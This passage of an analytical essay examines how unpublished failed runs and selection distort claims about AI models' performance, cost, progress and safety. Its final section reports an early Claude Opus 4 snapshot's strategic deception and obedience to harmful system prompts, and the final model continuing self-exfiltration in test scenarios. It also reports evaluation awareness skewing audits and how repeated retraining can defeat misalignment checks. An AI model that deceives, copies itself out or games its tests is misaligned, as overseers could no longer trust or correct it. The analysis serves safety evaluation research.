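Segments can also go missing for reasons unrelated to learning. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose last pretraining checkpoint, at step 3,009, was unreadable. The next stage started from step 2,909 instead, so the last hundred steps of pretraining contributed nothing to the released model.

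### Choosing among versions, and deciding what to release

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* includes a list of production runs with a failure on it, which companies seldom publish. Foreman lists five runs for August 2026. Two had finished, two were in progress, and one, for a model with 80 billion parameters, had broken down at step 14. Three optimisers failed at that size within the first 14 steps, and one of those attempts used about 6,100 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine running for an hour).

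Failures this early take little compute compared with a complete run. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a new team's three-month pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model, and argues that developers can't repeat a run of this kind to see whether a change would have helped. They therefore choose mostly among checkpoints within a run. The checkpoint with the best score may not stay ahead after later training, so the team gives the candidates a small amount of that training first and compares the results.

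For its largest model, the K2 team averaged the parameters of four checkpoints from the end of pretraining rather than picking one, and continued training from the average, a point the original run had never reached. After further training, it made five specialised versions by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever succeeds. It then merged the five into one. On the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made the outputs lose their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding.

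A finished model may still never reach the public. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the scarcity of very large models mainly to economics, since computing power spent on pretraining isn't available for later training or for serving users. A company might also hold back a model that fails its safety tests. When a company does release a model, it can publish a logbook like Meta's or just a list of scores.

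### How much computing goes into hidden work

The research group Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. According to press reports of documents that investors had seen, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and recorded $1 billion for research, a cost that its accounts spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it put research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025 cost about $500 million in total.

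In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share that went to final runs | Other spending for each dollar on final runs |
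|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The other spending covers small experiments, basic research and producing synthetic training data, as well as models the companies never released, so it isn't a measure of failure. The percentages are also uncertain. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, its share falls to about 7 per cent. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, one of which has a very uncertain training cost. Final runs also tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably larger than their share of the spending.

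Even so, the budget limits the number of attempts. The middle of Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the OpenAI models, implies a cost of about $390 million. The $4.5 billion that didn't go to final runs would have paid for at most eleven more runs of that size, and probably far fewer, because OpenAI had many other things to pay for. But if a small experiment costs a thousandth as much, the same money would buy more than 11,000 of them. In the nine-to-one example, a success after ten attempts was still 1.5-to-1 evidence, but after a hundred it was almost no evidence. So the success of a full-scale run is weak evidence for the method, and the success of any one trick in the recipe, which small experiments can test, may be no evidence.

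The limit on hidden attempts has probably risen since 2024. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing that year, including the cost of serving users, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Unless the cost of final runs has grown at the same rate, OpenAI can now afford more hidden attempts.

### Reports of abandoned pretraining at OpenAI

A prominent claim about failed large runs at OpenAI comes from outside the company. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed" as the basis of a new frontier model. They gave no evidence for this claim, which they used to argue for the strength of Google's chips in an article for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

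Their wording leaves open whether large runs failed, finished with disappointing results or never started. GPT-4.5 came out after GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company couldn't have trained the model on precisely the same systems as GPT-4. So OpenAI completed at least one very large run in this period, and the claim holds only if GPT-4.5 wasn't successful, wasn't broadly deployed or wasn't a new frontier model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), also writing for SemiAnalysis, add that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base.

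Epoch AI attributes the pattern mainly to OpenAI's choice. In 2024, researchers found much better methods for post-training, the stages that come after pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a company reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI then put its limited time and computing into post-training a smaller model. But Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at "GPT-5", which suggests that at least one large run fell short of expectations.

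Leaks, rather than public statements, suggest that OpenAI had problems too. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that the company had recently struggled with pretraining. According to an unnamed source cited by The Decoder, OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat to fix bugs in pretraining. In *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google*, Sun (2025) relayed a report that another model, Garlic, used the same fixes. Bugs in pretraining don't necessarily mean that OpenAI abandoned a run.

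Either failure or choice could have caused the long gap between new base models, so the gap isn't evidence for one over the other. The leaks make some technical trouble likely, and that trouble would also have made post-training look like a better use of money. The claim describes the situation in November 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a later report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud.

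### Inferring hidden attempts from an announced success

Even without leaks, a success can sometimes be evidence of earlier failures. Suppose a reader hears that a laboratory has completed a kind of run that seldom works. She may have followed this particular run from the start, or she may be someone who would have heard about whichever run succeeded. For each case, the table shows how strongly the news supports the laboratory having made ten attempts rather than one.

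| Chance that any one run succeeds | Chance of at least one success in ten | Ratio for ten attempts if she would hear of any success | Ratio if she picked this run in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 9.6 | 1 |

Someone who hears that a training run succeeded might infer that other runs failed unseen. If she picked that run in advance, this inference would be the inverse gambler's fallacy. The inference is sound if she would have heard of any run that succeeded, but it is strong only when success was unlikely.

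Foreman's list lets readers pick a run before it finishes. In August 2026, one of Argonne's runs for a 20-billion-parameter model had covered 13 per cent of its planned training text. If that run finishes, its success won't be a reason to suspect that the laboratory hid others. But the run had already completed about 6,000 steps when he listed it, so only what happens afterwards is free of selection.

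Product names are less reliable, because a company can save a name for a run that turns out well. Many people expected OpenAI to release a model called "GPT-5" as early as November 2023, and one appeared under that name in August 2025. If GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5, OpenAI kept the name for an attempt that it considered good enough. In that case, the people expecting GPT-5 had not picked out a particular run in advance, and "GPT-5 succeeded" means only that *some* run succeeded. Similarly, β in Isaacs and colleagues' example refers to a universe with life if there is one.

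Even if *No Second Run* describes its team's only full-scale attempt, a reader who first heard of it from its announcement also has to count similar attempts by other new teams.

She also has to consider that success may have been more likely than she thought. Suppose the chance of success per run is either 0.5 or 0.05, the laboratory made either one or ten attempts, and she considers all four combinations equally likely. If she would have heard of any success, the announcement raises the probability of ten attempts from 0.5 to 0.72 and the probability of the higher success rate from 0.5 to 0.77. If she then learns that the laboratory could afford only one attempt, the probability of the higher success rate rises to 0.91. If she learns instead that it made ten, that probability falls to 0.71.

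## How hidden runs distort claims about performance, stability, cost and progress

If a laboratory tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be too high, even if every test was fair. Suppose N versions are equally good. Each version's test score is its true score plus a random error, so the version with the luckiest error gets the best score. The table shows how much the best score exceeds the true score on average if the errors are normally distributed. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 11 points, which is about right for the leaderboard discussed below.

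| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 28 |

The first few versions add the most. With 27 versions, a laboratory would outrank a rival more than four times in five, even if the rival's only entry was truly 10 points better.

The general formula needs changing here, because the reported case is no longer a random pick. When the laboratory reports the best of N independent scores, the likelihood of a score x is

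N × p(x|θ) × F(x|θ)^(N−1)

where F(x|θ) is the chance that a single version scores below x. A reader who knows N can use this to correct the score. If she doesn't, she can't tell a good model from a mediocre one with many hidden siblings.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could enter several versions privately, look at the scores and publish only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for vision. The researchers found none from universities, which suggests that only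 some developers knew private testing was possible.

They also inferred from the public rankings that Google had tested models privately. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place a day later. A new model takes months to develop, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names to measure the effect of chance. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95 per cent limits, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.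 A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so those two versions probably differed in quality.

The site's operators replied that the paper's simulation of private testing was flawed. They compared it to complaining that the best three-point shooter in American professional basketball has an unfair advantage because he comes from the same pool as everyone else, when he leads mainly because he is better. They also argued that a developer who submits fewer versions than another has not been treated unfairly.

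The basketball comparison is right about part of the gain. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the versions' true scores and the random error in measuring them both have a standard deviation of 11 points, the top scorer of 27 versions will score about 31 points above the average one. About half of that lead will be luck, which would disappear if the site scored the winner again using only new votes.

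The simulation doesn't show how much of the gain is luck in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. With 20 versions, errors of 11 points would produce a gain of only about 20 points. In either case, most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between versions or from noisier scores than those in their experiment.

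Even a real gain can mislead, depending on what the reader wants to know. A score for the best of 27 versions is useful to someone who will use that version, but less useful for comparing two companies' methods if the other company entered only one. The score is also useful to users only if they can get the version that earned it. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it differed from the model Meta released.

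Private versions also give their developer more data. Singh and colleagues' share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one version to 19.4 per cent with three. When they replaced 70 per cent of a model's fine-tuning data with data from the site, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A company with many hidden versions can therefore improve its models' results on this test without making them much better at anything else. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but the count of private versions doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

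### Failure rates and repeated runs

A reader can correct a best score if she knows how many runs it was chosen from, but she can't estimate a failure rate from completed runs alone. If the laboratories would have hidden their failures however many there were, a hundred published successes are no better evidence of the failure rate than one.

Researchers can find the failure rate by repeating the same training run with different seeds and publishing every result. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* with five sizes of an existing small language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size already had one public run, and they added nine more, for a total of 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. They kept the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Only the seeds changed, which affected the starting parameters and how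 the text was divided into batches.

Most runs of the same model size reached similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. They found only two, both of the 410-million-parameter model, and these were also the only runs in which the loss spiked.

This test can miss bad runs because they increase the standard deviation it uses. If three runs out of ten were equally bad and the other seven identical, each bad run would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and none would count as an outlier. The loss curves don't have this problem, and the same two runs stand out in them.

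Two outliers in ten runs of the largest models is a rate of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 56 per cent. The 40 runs of smaller models had no outliers, so their rate is probably below about 7 per cent. Larger models may be less stable, but even if size made no difference, both outliers would have been among the largest models about 4 per cent of the time.

The original public run of the 410-million-parameter model was one of the eight normal ones, so nobody could have learned from it that some seeds go wrong. The two bad runs finished training, but with lower accuracy, and a company choosing a model to release would have dropped them.

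Statistics of the two bad runs' parameters began to look unusual long before their test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, and stopping a bad run at that point would save little.

Similar accuracy also hid some differences between runs. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between models that differed only in seed was about halfway between the level expected by chance and the maximum possible. One run may therefore be a good guide to how many questions a model of this kind will get right but a poor guide to which ones.

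It is hard to say how far these results apply to the largest models. The largest model in K2-Horizon has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest one here. Van der Wal and colleagues say they kept to small models because of the cost. They mention an earlier group that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ten different seeds but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

For bigger models, readers usually have only what a company says about a single run. DeepSeek, for example, reported that it trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, without any rollbacks or unrecoverable loss spikes. DeepSeek would probably have released V3 after a rougher run too, so the smooth training is some evidence that its method is stable. But readers can't tell from this report whether DeepSeek had abandoned other runs before this one.

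### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek also published a cost for V3, in its technical report of December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went on pretraining. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. When DeepSeek became famous the following month, many people repeated this figure as the cost of developing the model. The report had said that it covered only the official training run, and not "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a method to see what difference it makes.)

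Hidden failures would add to the cost. Suppose a complete run costs C and succeeds with probability θ, and a failed run uses up a fraction f of C before the team stops it. A team that keeps trying will have (1 − θ)/θ failures on average before its first success, so its expected spending on full-scale runs is

C × [1 + f(1 − θ)/θ]

If half of all runs succeed and a failed run uses 30 per cent of its budget, the total is 1.3 times the cost of the successful run. If one run in ten succeeds and every failed run uses its full budget, the total is 10 times that cost. For V3, the total would be about $7 million in the first case and $56 million in the second, but the published figure would be the same.

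Small experiments probably add more to the cost than failed large runs do. In Denain and Wu's comparison of three other companies, for each dollar spent on final training runs, the companies spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on other computing for research and development. If DeepSeek's spending was similar, the total for V3 would be about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek may have been more economical, and some of its research also served other models. None of these totals includes salaries, or the difference between renting chips and buying them.

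The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what a competent team would pay to train V3 again using the existing recipe. If the rental price is about right, it is also a lower limit on what DeepSeek spent on computing. Outsiders can check whether the figure is plausible, because the calculation a training run needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip must run at about a third of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is realistic.

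V3's $5.6 million can also be compared with the cost of other companies' final runs, such as the roughly $390 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for GPT-4.5, which suggests that V3's training was very cheap. But comparing it with another company's whole research budget is a mistake, because the budget includes the hidden runs and the $5.6 million doesn't. Published costs also pass through a filter, since the lowest of many figures will get the most attention. The costs that people remember are therefore probably lower than typical ones.

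### Time horizons and failed human attempts

Claims about progress compare results from different dates, so a filter that distorts every result by the same proportion may leave the trend intact. The time horizon measure used by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, seems to be an example, though the hidden attempts are by humans. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete the software tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

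METR estimates a task's length by having people attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objects that this leaves out everyone who failed. If someone works on a task for a day and gives up, that day isn't counted, so METR underestimates the length of hard tasks and the time horizons of models that complete them.

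Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the horizon's doubling time, which people use to forecast AI progress, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

A little algebra explains the difference. If the horizon h doubles every D months, then t months after some starting date

log₂ h = a + t/D

where a sets the level. Multiplying every horizon by the same number c adds log₂ c to a and leaves D alone. An increase of 28 to 47 per cent is worth between 0.36 and 0.56 of a doubling. If horizons double every six months, this means that models reached any given horizon two to three months earlier than the original trend line implies.

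The doubling time does change if the distortion grows or shrinks over time, though perhaps not by much. Suppose measured horizons double every six months for three years. If the filter had no effect on the first model's result, but the last model's true horizon was 47 per cent longer than measured, there were 6.56 doublings instead of 6, and the true doubling time was about 5.5 months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster than most. If it did, its estimates of how long those tasks take people would be too low. Only recent models can complete those tasks, so recent horizons would be too low by more than early ones, and progress would have been faster than the trend suggests.

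A reliable doubling time also doesn't show that models are improving at a steady rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

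### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The filter on OpenAI's pretraining runs may well have changed over time, which would distort the trend in the losses it published. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure in setting safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

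Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models for METR, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing, predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by less than the one before. The size of the break depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range for it as about 4 to 10 times.

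OpenAI's pretraining research may only appear to have suddenly sped up, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers went on finding improvements. It then solved the problem and applied two years of improvements at once, using computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have considered it as a more ordinary explanation than the obvious one, that research sped up, perhaps because AI was doing more of the work. gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

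If gw is right, the break in the curve comes from a filter. The curve shows only the models that OpenAI finished and chose to include, so two years of failed large runs would appear only as a flat stretch. The fitted lines imply a total fall of about 0.19 between late 2022 and late 2026. A steady fall of about 0.05 a year would have produced the same total. That is about twice the rate before the break and a third of the rate after it.

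Some details of the curve support this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Since GPT-4.5, a very expensive model, came out in February 2025, part of the fall in loss after February 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier.

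The 13 models also don't represent 13 separate pretraining runs. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, several points on the flat stretch are repeated measurements of much the same base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, though their capability scores are 127 and 149. A flat stretch made of such points shows that OpenAI wasn't releasing better base models, but its researchers may still have been learning how to train them.

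The evidence for the failures themselves is weaker. gw calls them "common knowledge" and links to SemiAnalysis, which gave no evidence for its similar claim about OpenAI. OpenAI could have chosen to spend its computing power on post-training, as Epoch AI believes it mostly did. That would produce the same flat stretch and backlog of unused improvements without any failed runs.

The way the curve was measured could also explain some of the flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so models after the change would look worse than they were. This could make the curve look too flat in 2024 and 2025, but it couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.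 OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

The curve leaves out the runs that would show which explanation is correct. The table shows what OpenAI's records from 2024 and 2025 should contain under each explanation.

| Explanation | Small test runs with a fixed amount of computing | Large runs that never became models |
|---|---|---|
| Research sped up in 2026 | Loss falls slowly until about the end of 2025 | Few, with about the loss that small runs predicted |
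| Large runs failed, and OpenAI later caught up | Loss falls steadily throughout | Several, with a higher loss than small runs predicted |
| OpenAI put its computing into post-training, then returned to pretraining | Loss falls steadily throughout | Few or none |

The small runs would be the most useful because they would separate the first explanation from the other two. OpenAI must have done many of them when choosing its recipes.

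In December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) presented in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a response to Pachocki's. The timing is less suspicious than OpenAI's because OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to publish, while OpenAI could have waited until its curve looked impressive. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that before 2026 it kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

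This supports gw's case somewhat. Anthropic was achieving better pretraining in 2024 and 2025, so the flat stretch probably reflects something particular to OpenAI. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, so some of the acceleration may have been real. It is hard to say how much, because the two companies measured loss on different text and METR warns that the curves are not directly comparable. Anthropic's curve also leaves out any runs it abandoned.

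Measures of the models' capabilities don't settle the question either. Techkoll reports that two indexes of AI capability, which combine the results of many tests, show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that improving this skill can raise test results even when pretraining barely changes. Post-training could therefore have kept the indexes rising while OpenAI's pretraining stood still, for whatever reason.

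In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist describes a related pattern in one of those indexes. The best score at any given time seems to start rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's scores start rising faster in late 2025. Looking at the companies separately, he finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, about a year apart. The industry-wide line tracks whichever company is ahead, so it is another best-of-N score. When a different company takes the lead, its delayed improvement can look like a second acceleration of the whole field.

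Even if OpenAI never publishes its hidden runs, its next few models will help show whether the recent fall in loss came from catching up on a backlog of improvements. Such a backlog can lower the loss only once. By gw's account, about five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four months. The steep part of the curve is therefore based on only a few large runs. If the loss keeps falling by about 0.156 a year through 2027, catching up will not be enough to explain it.

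## What a released model shows about its safety training

A laboratory may discard a model for being unsafe as well as for scoring badly. When it then releases one with good safety results, someone deciding whether to use that model mainly needs to know whether it is safe. A regulator thinking about the laboratory's next model, or a rival planning to copy the training method, needs to know whether the method reliably produces safe models.

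Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is very unlikely in the company's models. Three of the supporting arguments concern the training method: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, and the particular processes used this time. The fourth concerns tests of the models themselves. The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, because a poor method can still lead to a good release if the laboratory throws the bad models away.

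### Retraining until a candidate passes

Suppose a method produces a sound model with probability p and an unsound one otherwise. The laboratory's safety test passes every sound model and catches 90 per cent of unsound ones. Whenever a candidate fails, the laboratory discards it and trains another, with an independent chance of success, until one passes. The selection probability is 1 for a sound candidate and 0.1 for an unsound one, so the share of released models that are unsound is

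0.1(1 − p) / [p + 0.1(1 − p)]

About 9 per cent of released models are unsound if p is 0.5, and about 1 per cent if p is 0.9. Without the test, the figures would be 50 and 10 per cent. But because the laboratory keeps trying until a candidate passes, the pass alone gives an outsider no evidence about the method. Even a method that never works would produce a pass after ten attempts on average.

Knowing how many candidates were rejected would help. The last column of the table applies to a reader who initially thought the two values of p were equally likely.

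| Rejected candidates | Probability if p is 0.9 | Probability if p is 0.5 | Which method this favours | Chance that the released model is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | 1 | 1 | Neither | 5.1% |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 | The better one, by 1.7 to 1 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.25 | The worse one, by 3 to 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.0074 | 0.11 | The worse one, by 15 to 1 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.00066 | 0.050 | The worse one, by 76 to 1 | 9.0% |

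The number of rejected models matters even to someone who cares only about the released one. The released model passed the same test in every row, but rejections suggest a poor training method, and when the method is poor, a larger share of the models that pass are unsound.

The example assumes that each attempt is independent, but candidates may share a flaw that comes from the recipe. Suppose there is an even chance that the recipe is sound, and that a bad recipe yields only unsound models. If the test passes some unsound models at random, a laboratory that keeps retraining with a bad recipe will eventually get a pass. Half of all released models would then be unsound, the same share as with no testing. A single rejection would prove that the recipe was bad, but the outsider doesn't hear about rejections.

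Laboratories can also repair a failed candidate instead of starting again. A repair may remove the flaw, or only the sign of it that the test detects. When p is 0.5, a new candidate that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being sound, so repairing the old one is safer only if the repair has a better than 91 per cent chance of removing the flaw. When p is 0.1, a new candidate that passes has only a 53 per cent chance of being sound, so even a fairly unreliable repair may be the better choice.

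### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4 describes a repair of this kind. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, to examine an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

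In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal above all else, and some tests had obviously artificial details, so the results don't show how often the model would have deceived people in ordinary use. Anthropic still considered the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It had seen similar behavior in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

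Anthropic then found that it had accidentally left out the only dataset with harmful system prompts from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several other changes to the training besides restoring the dataset. One group of tests used system prompts with instructions to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied much less often, at a rate similar to that of earlier Claude models.

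This is evidence that a mistake in assembling the method's data can contribute to a model that outside testers would not release. Someone who saw only the final scores wouldn't have learned that. Anthropic changed the method between the two attempts, so they can't be counted as one failure in two, and the repaired method has produced one known result. A pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) later included an appendix on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training.

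Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so the evidence about that version is less direct than it could have been. Anthropic concluded from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the model's behaviour was by then roughly in line with that of other released models.

The final model did not pass every test either. When test scenarios presented Claude Opus 4 as having already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company judged that its security would stop any such attempt and that the model would seldom start one. The filter therefore depended partly on Anthropic's judgement of which flaws were tolerable, which is harder for an outsider to model than a test with a pass mark.

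### How much the seed matters

Repeated runs like those of van der Wal and colleagues would give a direct estimate of p, but theirs did not cover safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) comes closer, with five fine-tuned copies of each model that differed only in random seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. The harmfulness score varied most for a model with about a billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

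A range of 0.09 across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Since this was the most extreme case, the usual spread was probably smaller. Keeping the best of the five seeds would have helped a little, but fine-tuning at all mattered much more. However, this was ordinary fine-tuning that weakened the models' existing safety, so it may be a poor guide to how much the results of safety training vary.

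Models with similar averages can also differ in which requests they handle badly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier research had never compared refusal across training runs of one data recipe. It also cites a finding that randomness in sampling flips a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. A laboratory that tests each candidate only once per prompt could therefore mistake a lucky set of answers for a better model.

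### Errors shared by the test and the training

The figure of 90 per cent for the test is hard to establish. A laboratory might measure it by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the test finds, but it can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. Training tends to remove those flaws too, so the ones that remain are more likely to be flaws that nobody considered when designing either the training or the test. If the test catches only half of these, the share of released models that are unsound rises from 9 to 33 per cent when p is 0.5. Running the same test again won't help if it misses the same flaws every time.

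Training data can also spoil a test directly. The pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a Claude model played a part in a fictional scenario about misaligned AI. An early snapshot of Opus 4 sometimes treated details of the fiction as real. Anthropic largely eliminated this with further training, but concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model.

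In a 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical fault had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and Anthropic thinks the fault may have affected how much the reasoning reveals. The fault also affected two earlier models, so a comparison with them could easily fail to show the effect.

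Test results may also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses an analysis of the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the analysis linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because readers need such an estimate to judge how far the audit results apply outside the audit.

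Several tests with different weaknesses are much better than one. Suppose each test catches half of unsound models, and p is again 0.5. If the tests err independently, 20 per cent of released models are unsound with two tests, and 1.5 per cent with six. If all six miss the same models, the figure is 33 per cent, the same as with one test.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying on about half a dozen largely independent checks for misalignment. If one of them finds signs of it, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. The essay acknowledges that reusing the same checks many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. According to the essay, a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed checks could plausibly repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks and some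 bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a dangerous model through.

In the retraining example, extra rounds don't weaken the test, although they are a sign that p is low. Repairs do weaken it because the developer uses the test's results to decide what to change, so after many rounds any remaining flaws are mostly ones the test can't detect.

### Tests that played no part in the selection

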